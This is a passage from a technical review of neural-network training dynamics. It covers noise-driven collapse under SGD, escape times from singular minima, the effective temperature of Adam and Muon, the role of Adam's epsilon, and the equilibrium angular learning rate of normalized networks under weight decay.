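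The formula also relies on small learning rates. *Type-II Saddles and Probabilistic Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) uses the Lyapunov exponent, the average change per step in the logarithm of the distance from the saddle. SGD collapses onto the saddle when the exponent is negative and escapes when it is positive. In the $k = 2$ model near zero, this exponent is the average of $\log|1 + 2\eta\,\overline{xy}|$. At small $\eta$ it reproduces the threshold above. More noise strengthens the collapse only up to a point, because at very large $\eta$ most steps multiply $w$ by a factor larger than 1 in size and the exponent becomes positive again.

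### Evidence from image classifiers

Chen and colleagues looked for collapse in two standard convolutional networks, a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100. They replaced ReLU with GELU because ReLU has extra symmetries that make the invariant sets harder to identify. After training, they discarded units whose weight norm was below 10% of the largest in their layer. They then grouped the remaining units, counting two as identical if their weights differed by less than 10% of their norms.

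Several layers contained large clusters of nearly identical units. Units grouped by their incoming weights also had similar outgoing weights, as the theory requires. Higher learning rates generally left fewer independent units after 100,000 steps. In the VGG-16, the fraction of independent units fell steeply where the number of channels doubles from 256 to 512, which suggests that collapse removes capacity the network does not need.

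Weight decay complicates the learning-rate result. All these runs used weight decay of $5\times10^{-4}$, which shrinks unused units and the difference between two similar units. Over the same number of steps, a learning rate ten times higher applies ten times as much total decay. A separate experiment avoids this problem by keeping the learning rate fixed and randomly changing some labels in each batch. More label noise led to more collapse, which is better evidence that gradient noise is responsible.

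The theory predicts that a larger batch weakens the attraction at fixed learning rate and gradient covariance, but Chen and colleagues found that the number of independent units changed in complex ways with batch size, without a steady trend. So the experiments support attraction to simpler subnetworks and a role for noise in it, but they don't show that $\eta/B$ alone controls its strength.

Collapse can improve generalization. Chen and colleagues analyze a two-layer linear network that learns from a noisy teacher. The training data contain independent patterns of different strengths, and the network never learns those weaker than a threshold proportional to the learning rate and the label-noise variance. Weak patterns are mostly noise, so ignoring them lowers the test error. Varre and colleagues (2024), in *SGD vs GD*, similarly find that SGD with label noise lowers the rank of two-layer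 linear networks whatever the initialization, while gradient descent preserves the rank.

This also offers an explanation for the common practice of keeping the learning rate high long after the loss has levelled off. The loss looks constant, but the collapsing weights keep shrinking. When the learning rate drops, some invariant sets begin to repel, and weights that have shrunk further take longer to grow back. In the image classifiers, lowering the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01 later in training gave higher final test accuracy, and the networks had fewer independent units at the time of the drop.

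Collapse may not be permanent if the loss changes. *Percolation Dynamics in Optimization* (2026), which generalizes the threshold, reports peaks in the variance of the weights as a small network collapses under SGD, and another when a new task breaks up the collapsed structure. The temperature measured at one of these peaks would appear high just as the distribution was narrowing or reorganizing.

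### Escape from singular wells under Langevin noise

Langevin dynamics also stays longer in more degenerate wells, but for a different reason. Wang and Zhu (2026), in *An Eyring-Kramers Formula for Singular Wells*, calculate the mean time it takes to move from one zero-loss region to another over a barrier of height $\Delta L$. Either region may be a connected set of minima with singular points. At low loss temperature $T$ in $d$ dimensions, the mean time is

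$$\mathbb{E}[\tau] \approx K\;T^{\,\lambda - d/2}\,\Big(\log\frac{1}{T}\Big)^{m-1}\,e^{\Delta L/T},$$

where $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient of the starting well and $m-1$ is the power of the logarithm in its volume formula. The constant $K$ depends on the volume of the well and the curvatures at the saddle.

The formula gives the mean escape time as the mass in the well divided by the flow over the saddle. Before escaping, the process settles into a Gibbs distribution inside the well, whose total mass is proportional to $T^{\lambda}(\log(1/T))^{m-1}$. The flow over the saddle is proportional to $T^{d/2}e^{-\Delta L/T}$. A lower $\lambda$ means more mass for the same flow, so the process stays longer. For an ordinary quadratic minimum, $\lambda = d/2$ and $m = 1$, so the powers of $T$ cancel and only the exponential depends on temperature.

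The effect is moderate at realistic temperatures. In the running example with isotropic noise of unit variance, $T = \eta/(2B) = 0.00039$, and replacing a one-dimensional quadratic well by a quartic one multiplies the mean time by $T^{-1/4} \approx 7$, apart from constants. Wang and Zhu also work out a two-dimensional case in which the minima form a circle and the curvature across it vanishes at one point, and the mean time grows as $T^{-1/2}\log(1/T)\,e^{\Delta L/T}$.

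Their theorem requires an analytic loss on a compact, periodic parameter space and a single non-degenerate saddle on the lowest route between the wells. It also requires isotropic noise of constant strength, and they leave noise that varies with position, as in SGD, to future work. In the models $Q(w)x$, the noise assumption fails most clearly, because SGD has no noise at the bottom of a flat well or at the top of the barrier, whereas Langevin dynamics has the same noise at both.

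Seeing runs stay near a singular point is therefore not enough to identify the mechanism, but changing $\eta/B$ can help. For a barrier of 0.004, doubling the Langevin temperature from 0.00039 shortens the mean escape time by a factor of about 170. Under stochastic collapse, doubling $\eta/B$ instead doubles the part of the attraction that comes from noise. Halving the batch size is a better way to double $\eta/B$ than doubling the learning rate, because longer steps can jump out of a well that the noise alone would never leave.

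## Adam and other adaptive optimizers where gradients are close to zero

SGD stalls near singular points because its steps shrink with the gradients. Adam, the standard optimizer for language models, divides each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's size. Small gradients can therefore produce steps as large as those from large gradients, which changes the effective temperature and the directions in which the parameters can move.

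### Adam's temperature

For each parameter, Adam keeps a running average $m$ of the minibatch gradient $\hat g$ and a running average $v$ of its square:

$$m_k = \beta_1 m_{k-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,\hat g_k, \qquad v_k = \beta_2 v_{k-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,\hat g_k^2 .$$

The step is

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta\,\frac{m_k}{\sqrt{v_k} + \varepsilon} .$$

With the common settings $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.999$ (unrelated to the inverse temperature $\beta$), Adam averages the gradient over about 10 steps and the squared gradient over about 1,000. The constant $\varepsilon$, often $10^{-8}$, keeps the denominator away from zero. Adam also corrects both averages for starting at zero, which matters only early in training.

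If a parameter's single-example gradients have standard deviation $s$ and a negligible mean, its minibatch gradient has standard deviation $s/\sqrt{B}$, so $\sqrt{v} \approx s/\sqrt{B}$. As long as this is far above $\varepsilon$, Adam divides each minibatch gradient by its typical size, and the gradient moves the parameter by about $\eta$ in total, whatever $s$ is. Momentum spreads the move over several steps but doesn't enlarge it, because the weights in Adam's average add up to one.

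Adam therefore behaves like SGD with a learning rate of $\eta/(s/\sqrt{B} + \varepsilon)$ for this parameter. Putting that into the isotropic formula gives the loss temperature

$$T = \frac{\eta s^2}{2B\,(s/\sqrt{B} + \varepsilon)} \approx \begin{cases} \dfrac{\eta s}{2\sqrt{B}} & \text{if } s/\sqrt{B} \gg \varepsilon, \\[2ex] \dfrac{\eta s^2}{2B\varepsilon} & \text{if } s/\sqrt{B} \ll \varepsilon . \end{cases}$$

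While the noise is well above $\varepsilon$, the temperature depends on $\eta/\sqrt{B}$ instead of $\eta/B$. Far below $\varepsilon$, Adam is just SGD with the fixed learning rate $\eta/\varepsilon$. A learning rate of 0.1 would be far too high for Adam, so the following table uses 0.001 for Adam and keeps 0.1 for SGD, with 50,000 examples, a batch size of 128 and $\varepsilon = 10^{-8}$:

| $s$ | Typical move per gradient, Adam | Typical move per gradient, SGD | Posterior temperature, Adam | Posterior temperature, SGD |
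|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0088 | 2.2 | 19.5 |
| $10^{-2}$ | 0.001 | 0.000088 | 0.022 | 0.0020 |
| $10^{-4}$ | 0.001 | $8.8\times10^{-7}$ | 0.00022 | $2.0\times10^{-7}$ |
| $10^{-7}$ | 0.00047 | $8.8\times10^{-10}$ | $1.0\times10^{-7}$ | $2.0\times10^{-13}$ |
| $10^{-9}$ | 0.0000088 | $8.8\times10^{-12}$ | $1.9\times10^{-11}$ | $2.0\times10^{-17}$ |

The random moves stay the same size until $s$ approaches $10^{-7}$. The temperature falls from the first row on, because dividing by a smaller number also amplifies the mean gradient, which strengthens the pull back to the minimum.

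Adam's temperature still differs between parameters. The best diagonal preconditioner of Mandt and colleagues divides each gradient by its variance, which would make all the temperatures equal. Adam divides by the standard deviation, which reduces the differences but doesn't remove them. If $C = H$ and the Hessian's eigenvectors align with the parameter axes, Adam's temperature is proportional to $\sqrt{h}$, while SGD's is proportional to $h$.

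Monzio Compagnoni, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Methods through the Lens of SDEs*, derive the same result from a differential equation. Near a quadratic minimum with diagonal noise, their stationary variance for Adam is $\frac{\eta}{2h}\cdot\frac{s}{\sqrt B}$, which equals $T/h$ when $T$ is given by the first formula above. They also solve the case of SignSGD, which uses only the sign of each gradient. At small learning rates, its temperature is $\sqrt{\pi/2} \approx 1.25$ times Adam's.

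The evidence for these variances comes from convex quadratics. Monzio Compagnoni and colleagues also compared their equations with the training of small networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a breast cancer dataset. The loss curves agreed well, but that is a weaker test than matching the spread of the weights in each direction.

AdamW, a common variant, applies weight decay separately, without dividing it by $\sqrt{v}$. With decay $\gamma$, the stationary variance in the same paper becomes

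$$\frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{s/\sqrt{B}}{h + \gamma s/\sqrt{B}} ,$$

which cannot exceed $\eta/(2\gamma)$ however strong the noise is. In Bayesian terms, the decay acts as a Gaussian prior of variance $\eta/(2\gamma)$, the same for every parameter and every batch size, while the temperature of the loss still depends on $s$ and $B$. With $\eta = 0.001$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, the prior has a standard deviation of 0.07. (In normalized networks, AdamW's decay also controls how fast the weight vectors rotate.)

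All these formulas treat the denominator as constant. If it were constant, the momentum dynamics would have a Gibbs distribution in which position and momentum are independent. If the loss is also symmetric about zero, flipping the sign of the position alone would leave this distribution unchanged. *Long-Time Behavior of Zero-Noise Mean-Field Adam* (2026) proves that for a class of losses, noisy Adam has no stationary distribution with this symmetry, so the temperature is an approximation even when the noise is ideal.

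The formula also requires the mean gradient to be small compared with the noise. Within the stationary distribution, this means the curvature $h$ must satisfy $h \ll 2s/(\eta\sqrt{B})$. At the settings in the table, the limit is 1.8 for $s = 0.01$ and 0.018 for $s = 10^{-4}$, so when the noise in a direction vanishes, the temperature stops describing that direction unless its curvature vanishes too.

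### When the constant ε matters

In most measured networks, the default $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than the gradient noise. *On the $O(\frac{\sqrt{d}}{K^{1/4}})$ Convergence Rate of AdamW Measured by $\ell_1$ Norm* (2025) reports a noise variance, averaged over parameters, of about $10^{-6}$ for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, $10^{-9}$ for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, and $10^{-10}$ for GPT-2 on web text. The square roots are $10^{-3}$, $3\times10^{-5}$ and $10^{-5}$, all at least a thousand times the default $\varepsilon$. These are averages, though, so many parameters can still have almost no noise.

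Changing $\varepsilon$ should then have little effect on ordinary training, and *In Search of Adam's Secret Sauce* (2025) found similar validation perplexity for every value from $10^{-6}$ down to $10^{-15}$ in its language-model experiments. However, *The Hidden Ratio in Adam* (2026) found that standard Adam with $\varepsilon = 0$ produced invalid numbers at all three averaging settings tried on a 20-million-parameter language model. A parameter whose gradient is always zero would cause this, because its update is zero divided by zero.

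Published values of $\varepsilon$ are not always comparable. *Watch Your Step* (2026) puts the constant inside the square root, as $\sqrt{v + \varepsilon}$, so a value of $10^{-8}$ gives the denominator a minimum of $10^{-4}$. This is ten thousand times the minimum it would have with the same value outside the root.

Adam can keep moving near an interpolating minimum even though the gradient noise vanishes there. When $v$ is small enough that $\varepsilon$ dominates the denominator of the update, the effective learning rate is $\eta/\varepsilon$, or 100,000 at $\eta = 0.001$ and $\varepsilon = 10^{-8}$. Without momentum, this learning rate is stable only where the curvature is below $2\times10^{-5}$, and with $\beta_1 = 0.9$ only below $4\times10^{-4}$. In steeper directions the parameters bounce across the minimum, which keeps $v$ from falling to zero.

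*A Self-Generated Floor on Adam's ε* (2026) estimates that these oscillations alone give the denominator a floor of $5\times10^{-10}$ to $5\times10^{-9}$ at learning rates from 0.001 to 0.01. This is just below the default $\varepsilon$, which would explain why lowering $\varepsilon$ from its default often has no effect. The estimate applies to full-batch training in high precision on small and medium-sized problems. With minibatches, gradient noise mainly determines the floor instead.

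A larger $\varepsilon$ makes Adam more like SGD. *Principled Approximation Methods for Efficient and Scalable Deep Learning* (2025) proves that Adam converges at an SGD-like rate if $\varepsilon$ is large enough. A fixed $\varepsilon$ also has more effect in larger networks, because the gradient of each parameter is smaller. *Don't be lazy* (2025) recommends reducing $\varepsilon$ in inverse proportion to the width, with a further reduction for depth in the hidden layers. Scaling up a model without changing $\varepsilon$ may therefore move some of its parameters from the first temperature formula to the second.

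*Replaying the Same Gradients at a Different ε* (2026) measures the effect of $\varepsilon$ on one rare row of a language model's weights during 60,000 steps of training on WikiText-103. At every step, the program computes the update a second time from the same running averages, using a different $\varepsilon$, and adds up these alternative updates. The sum is exact for the recorded gradients, but a real run with the other $\varepsilon$ would have had different parameters and different gradients.

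### Motion along null directions

Adam can move along directions in which no example has a gradient, unlike SGD, because it rescales each coordinate separately. Suppose the loss depends on two parameters only through $w_1 + 2w_2$. Every gradient is then a multiple of $(1, 2)$, so no example has a gradient along $(2, -1)$. Adam divides each coordinate by $\sqrt{v}$, where $v$ is a running average of the squared gradient. Since $\sqrt{v}$ is twice as large for the second coordinate, Adam's steps are parallel to $(1, 1)$, so they have a component along $(2, -1)$.

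Suppose training starts at $(1, 1)$ and the loss is lowest where $w_1 + 2w_2 = 0$. SGD moves toward $(0.4, -0.2)$, where $2w_1 - w_2$ keeps its initial value of 1, while Adam moves toward $(0, 0)$, where $2w_1 - w_2$ is 0. The two optimizers reach different points with equally low loss.

Every Adam step in this example changes $w_1$ and $w_2$ equally, so $w_1 - w_2$ never changes. Once the loss confines $w_1 + 2w_2$, both parameters are confined, so the motion along the null direction is not by itself free diffusion. The parameters can wander along the valley only if the ratio between the two denominators changes over time, which can happen when different examples have gradients in different directions.

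Adam, like SGD, does not move a parameter that no prediction depends on. The gradient is exactly zero, so $m$ and the step are also zero, provided that $\varepsilon$ is positive. The computed gradient must be exactly zero too. A rounding error of $10^{-7}$ is ten times the default $\varepsilon$, so Adam can turn recurring errors of this size into nearly full-sized steps.

A classifier's output layer provides a real example of a null direction that spans several coordinates. Adding the same vector to every class's output weights shifts all the scores equally, which leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged. The gradients with respect to the scores sum to zero over the classes, so SGD never moves in this direction. Adam divides each entry by its own $\sqrt{v}$, and the rescaled entries generally no longer sum to zero.

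Shirodkar (2026), in *Dead-Direction Conditioners*, measured the effect in a one-block transformer trained on addition modulo 113. SGD kept the shared component of the output weights at its initial size, while AdamW increased it by a factor of 1.19 over 8,000 steps. Shirodkar describes this drift as a random walk whose distance is proportional to $\eta$ times the square root of the number of steps. Adding the z-loss, a penalty on the overall size of the scores, increased the drift because it gives the null direction a small steady gradient, which Adam amplifies into a drift proportional to the number of steps. In that comparison, the component grew to seven times its initial size with the penalty and three times without it. This is a single-author preprint and the network is very small, but the mechanism follows directly from Adam's update.

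Such motion breaks some of the rules that hold for SGD. The gradient of a loss is always perpendicular to the loss's symmetry directions, and *Neural Mechanics* (2020) uses this to derive quantities that gradient descent conserves in continuous time. *Transformative or Conservative?* (2025) searched numerically for conserved quantities in a simplified continuous version of Adam on two-layer linear networks. It found none, except in the scalar network $abx$, where $|a| - |b|$ replaces the $a^2 - b^2$ that gradient descent conserves.

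### The slow drift under Adam

Adam also changes the slow drift that gradient noise causes along a valley. Li, Wen and Lyu (2025) extend the theory of this drift from SGD to Adam in *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness*. They assume that $1 - \beta_2$ is of order $\eta^2$, so that Adam's denominators change as slowly as the position in the valley. The noise covariance $C$ then enters the drift as $SCS$, where $S$ is the diagonal matrix of Adam's rescaling factors.

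When the gradient noise has covariance proportional to the Hessian $H$, Adam lowers the sum of the square roots of the diagonal entries of $H$, whereas SGD lowers the trace of $H$. In both cases, the position along the valley has no effective temperature.

In the regression model with coefficients $u_j^2 - v_j^2$, SGD favours a small weighted sum of absolute coefficients, while Adam favours a small weighted sum of their square roots. Adam therefore more strongly prefers solutions with few nonzero coefficients. In experiments on this model, Li and colleagues found that Adam recovered the sparse solution from less data than SGD needed. Adam had no such advantage in deep matrix factorization, where a good solution has low rank instead of many zero entries.

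### Adam at a singular point

The model $f = w^2x$ with purely random labels shows how much the rescaling matters. Under SGD, $w$ collapses to zero because the standard deviation of the gradient noise, $s = 2|w|$ for labels of variance 1, shrinks with it. Adam cancels this factor. If $v$ keeps up with the changes in $w$, the random part of each step has variance $\eta^2$ everywhere, and the average step towards zero is $\eta\sqrt{B}\,w^2$. The two balance at

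$$p(w) \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{2\sqrt{B}}{3\eta}\,|w|^3\right),$$

which is a proper distribution with a finite width. At $\eta = 0.001$ and $B = 128$, its standard deviation is 0.031. The posterior for 50,000 examples has a standard deviation of 0.046, so the two are surprisingly close, but their shapes differ, and the match depends on the learning rate.

The number is only rough because $w$ moves about 0.03 over the 1,000 steps that $v$ averages, which is the width of the whole distribution. Because $v$ changes slowly, $w$ can shrink for a while as it does under SGD. It should still not collapse completely, since a smaller $w$ eventually lowers $v$ and makes the steps large again. The constant $\varepsilon$ would prevent this recovery only for $|w|$ below about $6\times10^{-8}$, a region far narrower than a single step.

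In *Dead Directions*, Shirodkar (2026) proves that the Fisher matrix along a degenerate direction shrinks as a power of the distance to the singular set, which is a general version of the fading that Adam offsets here. The exponent identifies the order of the degeneracy. The proof that a training run follows this law covers SGD and specially constructed optimizers, but the corresponding law for ordinary Adam is an open problem.

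### The lag of the second-moment average

With $\beta_2 = 0.999$, the denominator $\sqrt{v}$ can fall by at most 0.05% per step. If the noise drops a thousandfold, the denominator needs 13,800 steps, or 35 epochs of the running example, to fall by the same factor. Until then, Adam behaves like SGD with a fixed learning rate for each parameter, and the temperature falls as $s^2$ instead of $s$, so a temperature computed from the current noise alone is too high.

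The opposite case is more dangerous. Suppose a parameter has had no gradient for a long time, as can happen to the weights of a rare word in a language model, so $v$ is close to zero. A single gradient $g$ then raises $v$ to $0.001g^2$, which makes the denominator only $0.032|g|$. Over the following steps, the parameter moves about $32\eta$ in total, whatever the size of $g$, as long as the denominator is well above $\varepsilon$. If the gradient instead stays at $g$, the step size grows for about 12 steps and peaks at $6.6\eta$.

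*Stable and low-precision training for large-scale vision-language models* (2023) traces sudden spikes in the training loss to this lag. In the layer that takes image patches as input, the second-moment average was out of date and smaller than the current squared gradients, which made the updates too large. Lowering $\beta_2$ removed the spikes. *A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2023) analyzes language models with 7 to 546 billion parameters and also attributes their loss spikes to Adam itself, the one element common to all affected runs.

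Adam's loss can spike near a minimum even without new data. As gradients shrink, $\sqrt{v}$ shrinks and the effective learning rate $\eta/\sqrt{v}$ rises. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) demonstrates this on a one-dimensional quadratic, where the loss falls steadily and then jumps once the effective learning rate reaches a critical value. With $\beta_1 = 0.9$, that value is $38/h$, where $h$ is the curvature. For $h = 1$ and $\eta = 0.001$, a run whose gradients start near 1 and vanish quickly would reach it after about 21,000 steps, or 54 epochs. SGD would have settled at the minimum. A temperature computed from the weight variance would be high if the measurement included such a jump, even though gradient noise didn't cause it.

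### The square-root scaling rule

Because Adam's temperature depends on $\eta/\sqrt{B}$, a batch four times larger needs a learning rate only twice as high to keep the same temperature. Malladi, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms*, derive this rule for the whole path of training. Their argument starts from a constant mean gradient $\bar g$ with much stronger noise of standard deviation $s/\sqrt{B}$. After $k$ steps, the displacement has mean and variance

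$$-\frac{k\eta\sqrt{B}}{s}\,\bar g \qquad\text{and}\qquad k\eta^2 .$$

Both stay the same if $\eta$ grows as $\sqrt{B}$ and $k$ shrinks as $1/B$, which keeps the number of epochs fixed. One Adam step therefore corresponds to a time of $\eta^2$ in their differential equation, compared with $\eta$ for SGD.

When the batch size grows by a factor $\kappa$, the full rule requires multiplying $\eta$ by $\sqrt{\kappa}$, multiplying $1-\beta_1$ and $1-\beta_2$ by $\kappa$, and dividing $\varepsilon$ by $\sqrt{\kappa}$. Going from a batch size of 128 to 512 then gives $\eta = 0.002$, $\beta_1 = 0.6$, $\beta_2 = 0.996$ and $\varepsilon = 5\times10^{-9}$. If $\beta_1$ starts at 0.9, the batch size can grow at most tenfold, because $\beta_1$ then reaches zero.

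Malladi and colleagues tested the rule on image classifiers for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, on the language model RoBERTa-large and on a 12-layer GPT. On CIFAR-10, accuracy at batch sizes of 256 and 8,192 differed by at most 3 percentage points. In the larger experiments, the difference was at most 1.5 points of accuracy or 0.5 in perplexity. They also simulated the differential equation for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, and the simulation closely tracked the gradient norm and the trace of the noise covariance. These tests support the equation as a description of training but do not check its stationary distribution. The theory also needs the noise to dominate the mean gradient. They show that no such differential equation exists if the mean gradient is much larger than the noise.

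Monzio Compagnoni and colleagues argue that Malladi's equations are accurate mainly near minima. They keep Malladi's scaling of the learning rate, but they multiply $1-\beta_1$ and $1-\beta_2$ by $\sqrt{\kappa}$ instead of $\kappa$, and they also multiply AdamW's weight decay by $\sqrt{\kappa}$. They tested these rules on a language model with 160 million parameters, trained on up to 10 billion tokens, and report that they might work better in practice.

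*Effective continuous equations for adaptive SGD* (2025) finds more than one consistent way to take the small-learning-rate limit, and the square-root rule follows from only one of them. *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (2026) still applies the rule to the learning rate and weight decay in batch-size experiments on five text datasets.

The best learning rate does not always follow the square-root rule. For a 30-million-parameter language model, *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (2025) found that the best learning rate was only about 3 times higher at a batch size of 1,024 than at a batch size of 1, while the rule predicts 32 times. If the gradient noise is equal, Adam's temperature at the larger batch size is about a tenth of its value at the smaller one, so the runs with the best validation loss did not share a common temperature.

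*Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) calls square-root scaling a local approximation, for two reasons. The best learning rate levels off at large batch sizes, which lowers the exponent below one half. If the batch size changes abruptly during a run, the second-moment average lags behind, which can push the exponent towards 1, the value for SGD. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) reviews a proposed law in which the best learning rate even falls once the batch size exceeds the gradient noise scale. A rule that preserves the temperature is useful for comparing runs, but these results are a reason not to substitute it for tuning.

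### Muon

Muon applies a similar normalization to whole weight matrices. It keeps the momentum matrix's singular vectors and sets every nonzero singular value to 1. Without noise, the step would not shrink near a minimum. But *Muon Under Gradient Noise and the Limits of Orthogonalization Near Optima* (Xie, 2026) shows that if independent Gaussian noise dominates the gradient, the average update is proportional to the mean gradient, as in SGD.

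For a large $N \times N$ matrix and no momentum, Xie's constants imply a loss temperature of

$$T \approx 0.59\,\frac{\eta s}{\sqrt{NB}} .$$

This temperature, like Adam's, is proportional to $s$ and to $\eta/\sqrt{B}$. It is about 39% higher than that of an SGD run whose learning rate gives the same average update, because setting the singular values to 1 adds randomness. With a momentum of 0.95, the excess in accumulated noise falls to 8% for $64 \times 64$ matrices but never disappears.

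Momentum also raises Muon's overall temperature, but not Adam's. Averaging with a momentum of 0.95 makes the noise in the matrix 6.2 times weaker, and the normalization then scales up both the noise and the mean gradient. The average response to a given gradient is therefore 6.2 times stronger than without momentum.

Xie checked the theory in simulations on quadratic losses and on gradients from transformers with frozen weights. The results suggest switching from Muon to SGD with momentum once noise dominates, but Xie leaves testing this in full training runs to future work. Practical versions of Muon only approximate the normalization, and *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) points out that they do not fully rescale directions with very small singular values. This limits how much tiny gradients are amplified, much as $\varepsilon$ does in Adam.

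## Normalized networks with weight decay: the equilibrium angular learning rate

Adam keeps its steps large by dividing each gradient by its recent size. Plain SGD can behave similarly if the network has normalization layers and training uses weight decay. The weight vectors then get shorter as the gradients get smaller, and a step of a given size turns a shorter vector further.

### Scale invariance

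A normalization layer takes the signal a unit computes from its incoming weights, subtracts its mean and divides by its standard deviation. Batch normalization, the usual kind in image classifiers, computes both over the minibatch. If all the incoming weights double, the signal and its standard deviation double too, and the output is the same as before. The loss therefore depends only on the direction of the weight vector $w$:

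$$L(\alpha w) = L(w) \quad\text{for every } \alpha > 0 .$$

Differentiating with respect to $\alpha$ at $\alpha = 1$ gives $w\cdot\nabla L(w) = 0$, so the gradient is perpendicular to the weight vector. Differentiating with respect to $w$ gives $\nabla L(\alpha w) = \nabla L(w)/\alpha$, so the gradient shrinks as $1/\|w\|$. Differentiating again shows that the curvature shrinks as $1/\|w\|^2$. These results hold for the loss on any minibatch, so the radial direction is a null direction, in which SGD has no gradient noise.

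In the Bayesian posterior, the length and direction of the weight vector are independent. The strength of the weight decay sets the width of the Gaussian prior, but a Gaussian prior of any width makes all directions equally likely, so this strength doesn't affect the posterior's predictions. Weight decay does affect SGD, because it changes the length of the weight vector, which determines how far a given step turns it.

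Some parameters in a normalized network are not scale-invariant, including the biases, the learnable gains of the normalization layers and usually the weights of the output layer. Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2023) point out in *Rotational Equilibrium* that batch normalization makes each unit's weight vector scale-invariant, while layer normalization makes only the weights of a whole layer, taken together, scale-invariant.

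### The balance between steps and decay

Let $g$ be the root-mean-square length of the minibatch gradient when $\|w\| = 1$, so that at other lengths it is $g/\|w\|$. Let $\gamma$ be the strength of the weight decay. (Papers on this subject usually write $\lambda$, which here stands for the learning coefficient.) One step of SGD is

$$w' = (1-\eta\gamma)\,w - \eta\,\hat g(w) .$$

The two terms on the right are perpendicular, so by Pythagoras the squared length becomes, on average,

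$$\|w'\|^2 = (1-\eta\gamma)^2\,\|w\|^2 + \frac{\eta^2g^2}{\|w\|^2} .$$

The decay removes about $2\eta\gamma\|w\|^2$ per step, and the gradient adds $\eta^2g^2/\|w\|^2$. A long vector loses more than it gains and a short one gains more than it loses, so the length settles where the two are equal:

$$\|w\|^4 = \frac{\eta g^2}{2\gamma} .$$

The angle that the vector turns in one step is the length of the sideways step, $\eta g/\|w\|$, divided by the length of the vector. At equilibrium this is

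$$\frac{\eta g}{\|w\|^2} = \sqrt{2\eta\gamma} .$$

The equilibrium angle does not depend on $g$ or the batch size. In the running example with weight decay $5\times10^{-4}$, it is 0.01 radian, or about half a degree. The length approaches equilibrium over roughly $1/(2\eta\gamma) = 10{,}000$ steps, or 26 epochs.

If successive steps were unrelated and the loss did not hold the vector in place, the average cosine between the vector's current and starting directions would be $e^{-\eta\gamma k}$ after $k$ steps, or 0.61 after 10,000 steps.

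Now let the gradients shrink, as they do when a network fits its training data. The next table compares the equilibrium with a vector whose length stays fixed:

| $g$ | Equilibrium length | Effective learning rate $\eta/\|w\|^2$ | Angle per step | Angle per step at fixed length 3.16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.16 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 0.01 | 0.316 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

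The effective learning rate in the third column is the learning rate that SGD would need on the unit sphere to turn the vector by the same angle. To get a temperature for the direction, put this rate into the isotropic formula. If noise dominates the gradient and spreads evenly over the $d$ components of the vector, the loss temperature is

$$T \approx \frac{g}{d}\,\sqrt{\frac{\eta\gamma}{2}} .$$

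A tenfold drop in $g$ therefore lowers the temperature tenfold, compared with a hundredfold at fixed length. Since $g$ is proportional to $1/\sqrt{B}$ in this regime, $T$ is proportional to $\sqrt{\eta\gamma/B}$. The nominal temperature $\eta/B$ omits the weight decay $\gamma$, even though $T$ depends on $\gamma$ as strongly as on the learning rate $\eta$.

Weight decay shortens the vector by at most a fraction $\eta\gamma$ per step, so after a sudden tenfold drop in $g$, the length takes at least 23,000 steps, or 59 epochs of the running example, to reach its new equilibrium. Until then, the vector turns more slowly than the formula predicts.

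Measuring the equilibrium angle also doesn't show that the motion is random. The derivation uses the total length of the minibatch gradient, including its mean, so a full-batch run with no noise has the same equilibrium angle. Someone who measures 0.01 radian per step knows that the lengths are in balance but still has to check how much of the gradient is noise.

### Measurements of the angle

Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Spherical Motion Dynamics*, prove that the squared length of the weights converges exponentially to its equilibrium value, up to a small variance. They assume that the mean squared gradient at unit length stays constant. In practice it only needs to change slowly, because the weights can then follow the moving equilibrium. They trained a ResNet-50 image classifier on ImageNet with a learning rate of 0.2 and weight decay of $10^{-4}$, and in the layer they plotted,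 the length and the angle agreed well with the theory.

With momentum $\mu$, the angle per step is $\sqrt{2\eta\gamma/(1+\mu)}$, which is 0.0073 radian in the running example at $\mu = 0.9$. Momentum makes successive steps point in similar directions, so over many steps the vector turns as far as it would with independent steps of $\sqrt{2\eta\gamma/(1-\mu)}$, or 0.032 radian each.

A drop in the learning rate takes the network out of equilibrium. If $\eta$ falls by a factor $k$, the equilibrium length falls by a factor $k^{1/4}$, and Wan and colleagues show that plain SGD needs at least $\log(k)/(4\eta\gamma)$ steps to reach the new length, where $\eta$ is the new rate. Going from 0.1 to 0.01 in the running example would take at least 115,000 steps, or 294 epochs. Momentum of 0.9 cuts this minimum to a tenth. In a standard ImageNet schedule with three tenfold drops, the angle reached its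 new equilibrium within 15 epochs of the first drop but not after the later ones. Dividing the weights by $10^{1/4}$ at each drop removed the delay.

Many published runs are therefore out of equilibrium in their last phase, which is when people most often want to assign them a temperature. For those runs, the measured length is a better guide than $\sqrt{2\eta\gamma}$.

Kosson and colleagues extend the theory to other optimizers by treating training as a random walk in which noise dominates. For AdamW, a weight vector with $d$ components has the equilibrium values

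$$\|w\| = \sqrt{\frac{\eta d}{2\gamma}}, \qquad \text{angle per step} = \sqrt{2\eta\gamma\,\frac{1-\beta_1}{1+\beta_1}} ,$$

where $\beta_1$ is the averaging constant for the gradient. With $\eta = 0.001$, $\gamma = 0.1$ and $\beta_1 = 0.9$, the vector turns 0.0032 radian per step. The size of the gradient appears in neither formula, because Adam has already divided it out. Under AdamW, then, the weights do not shrink when the gradient noise does, as long as the noise stays well above Adam's constant $\varepsilon$.

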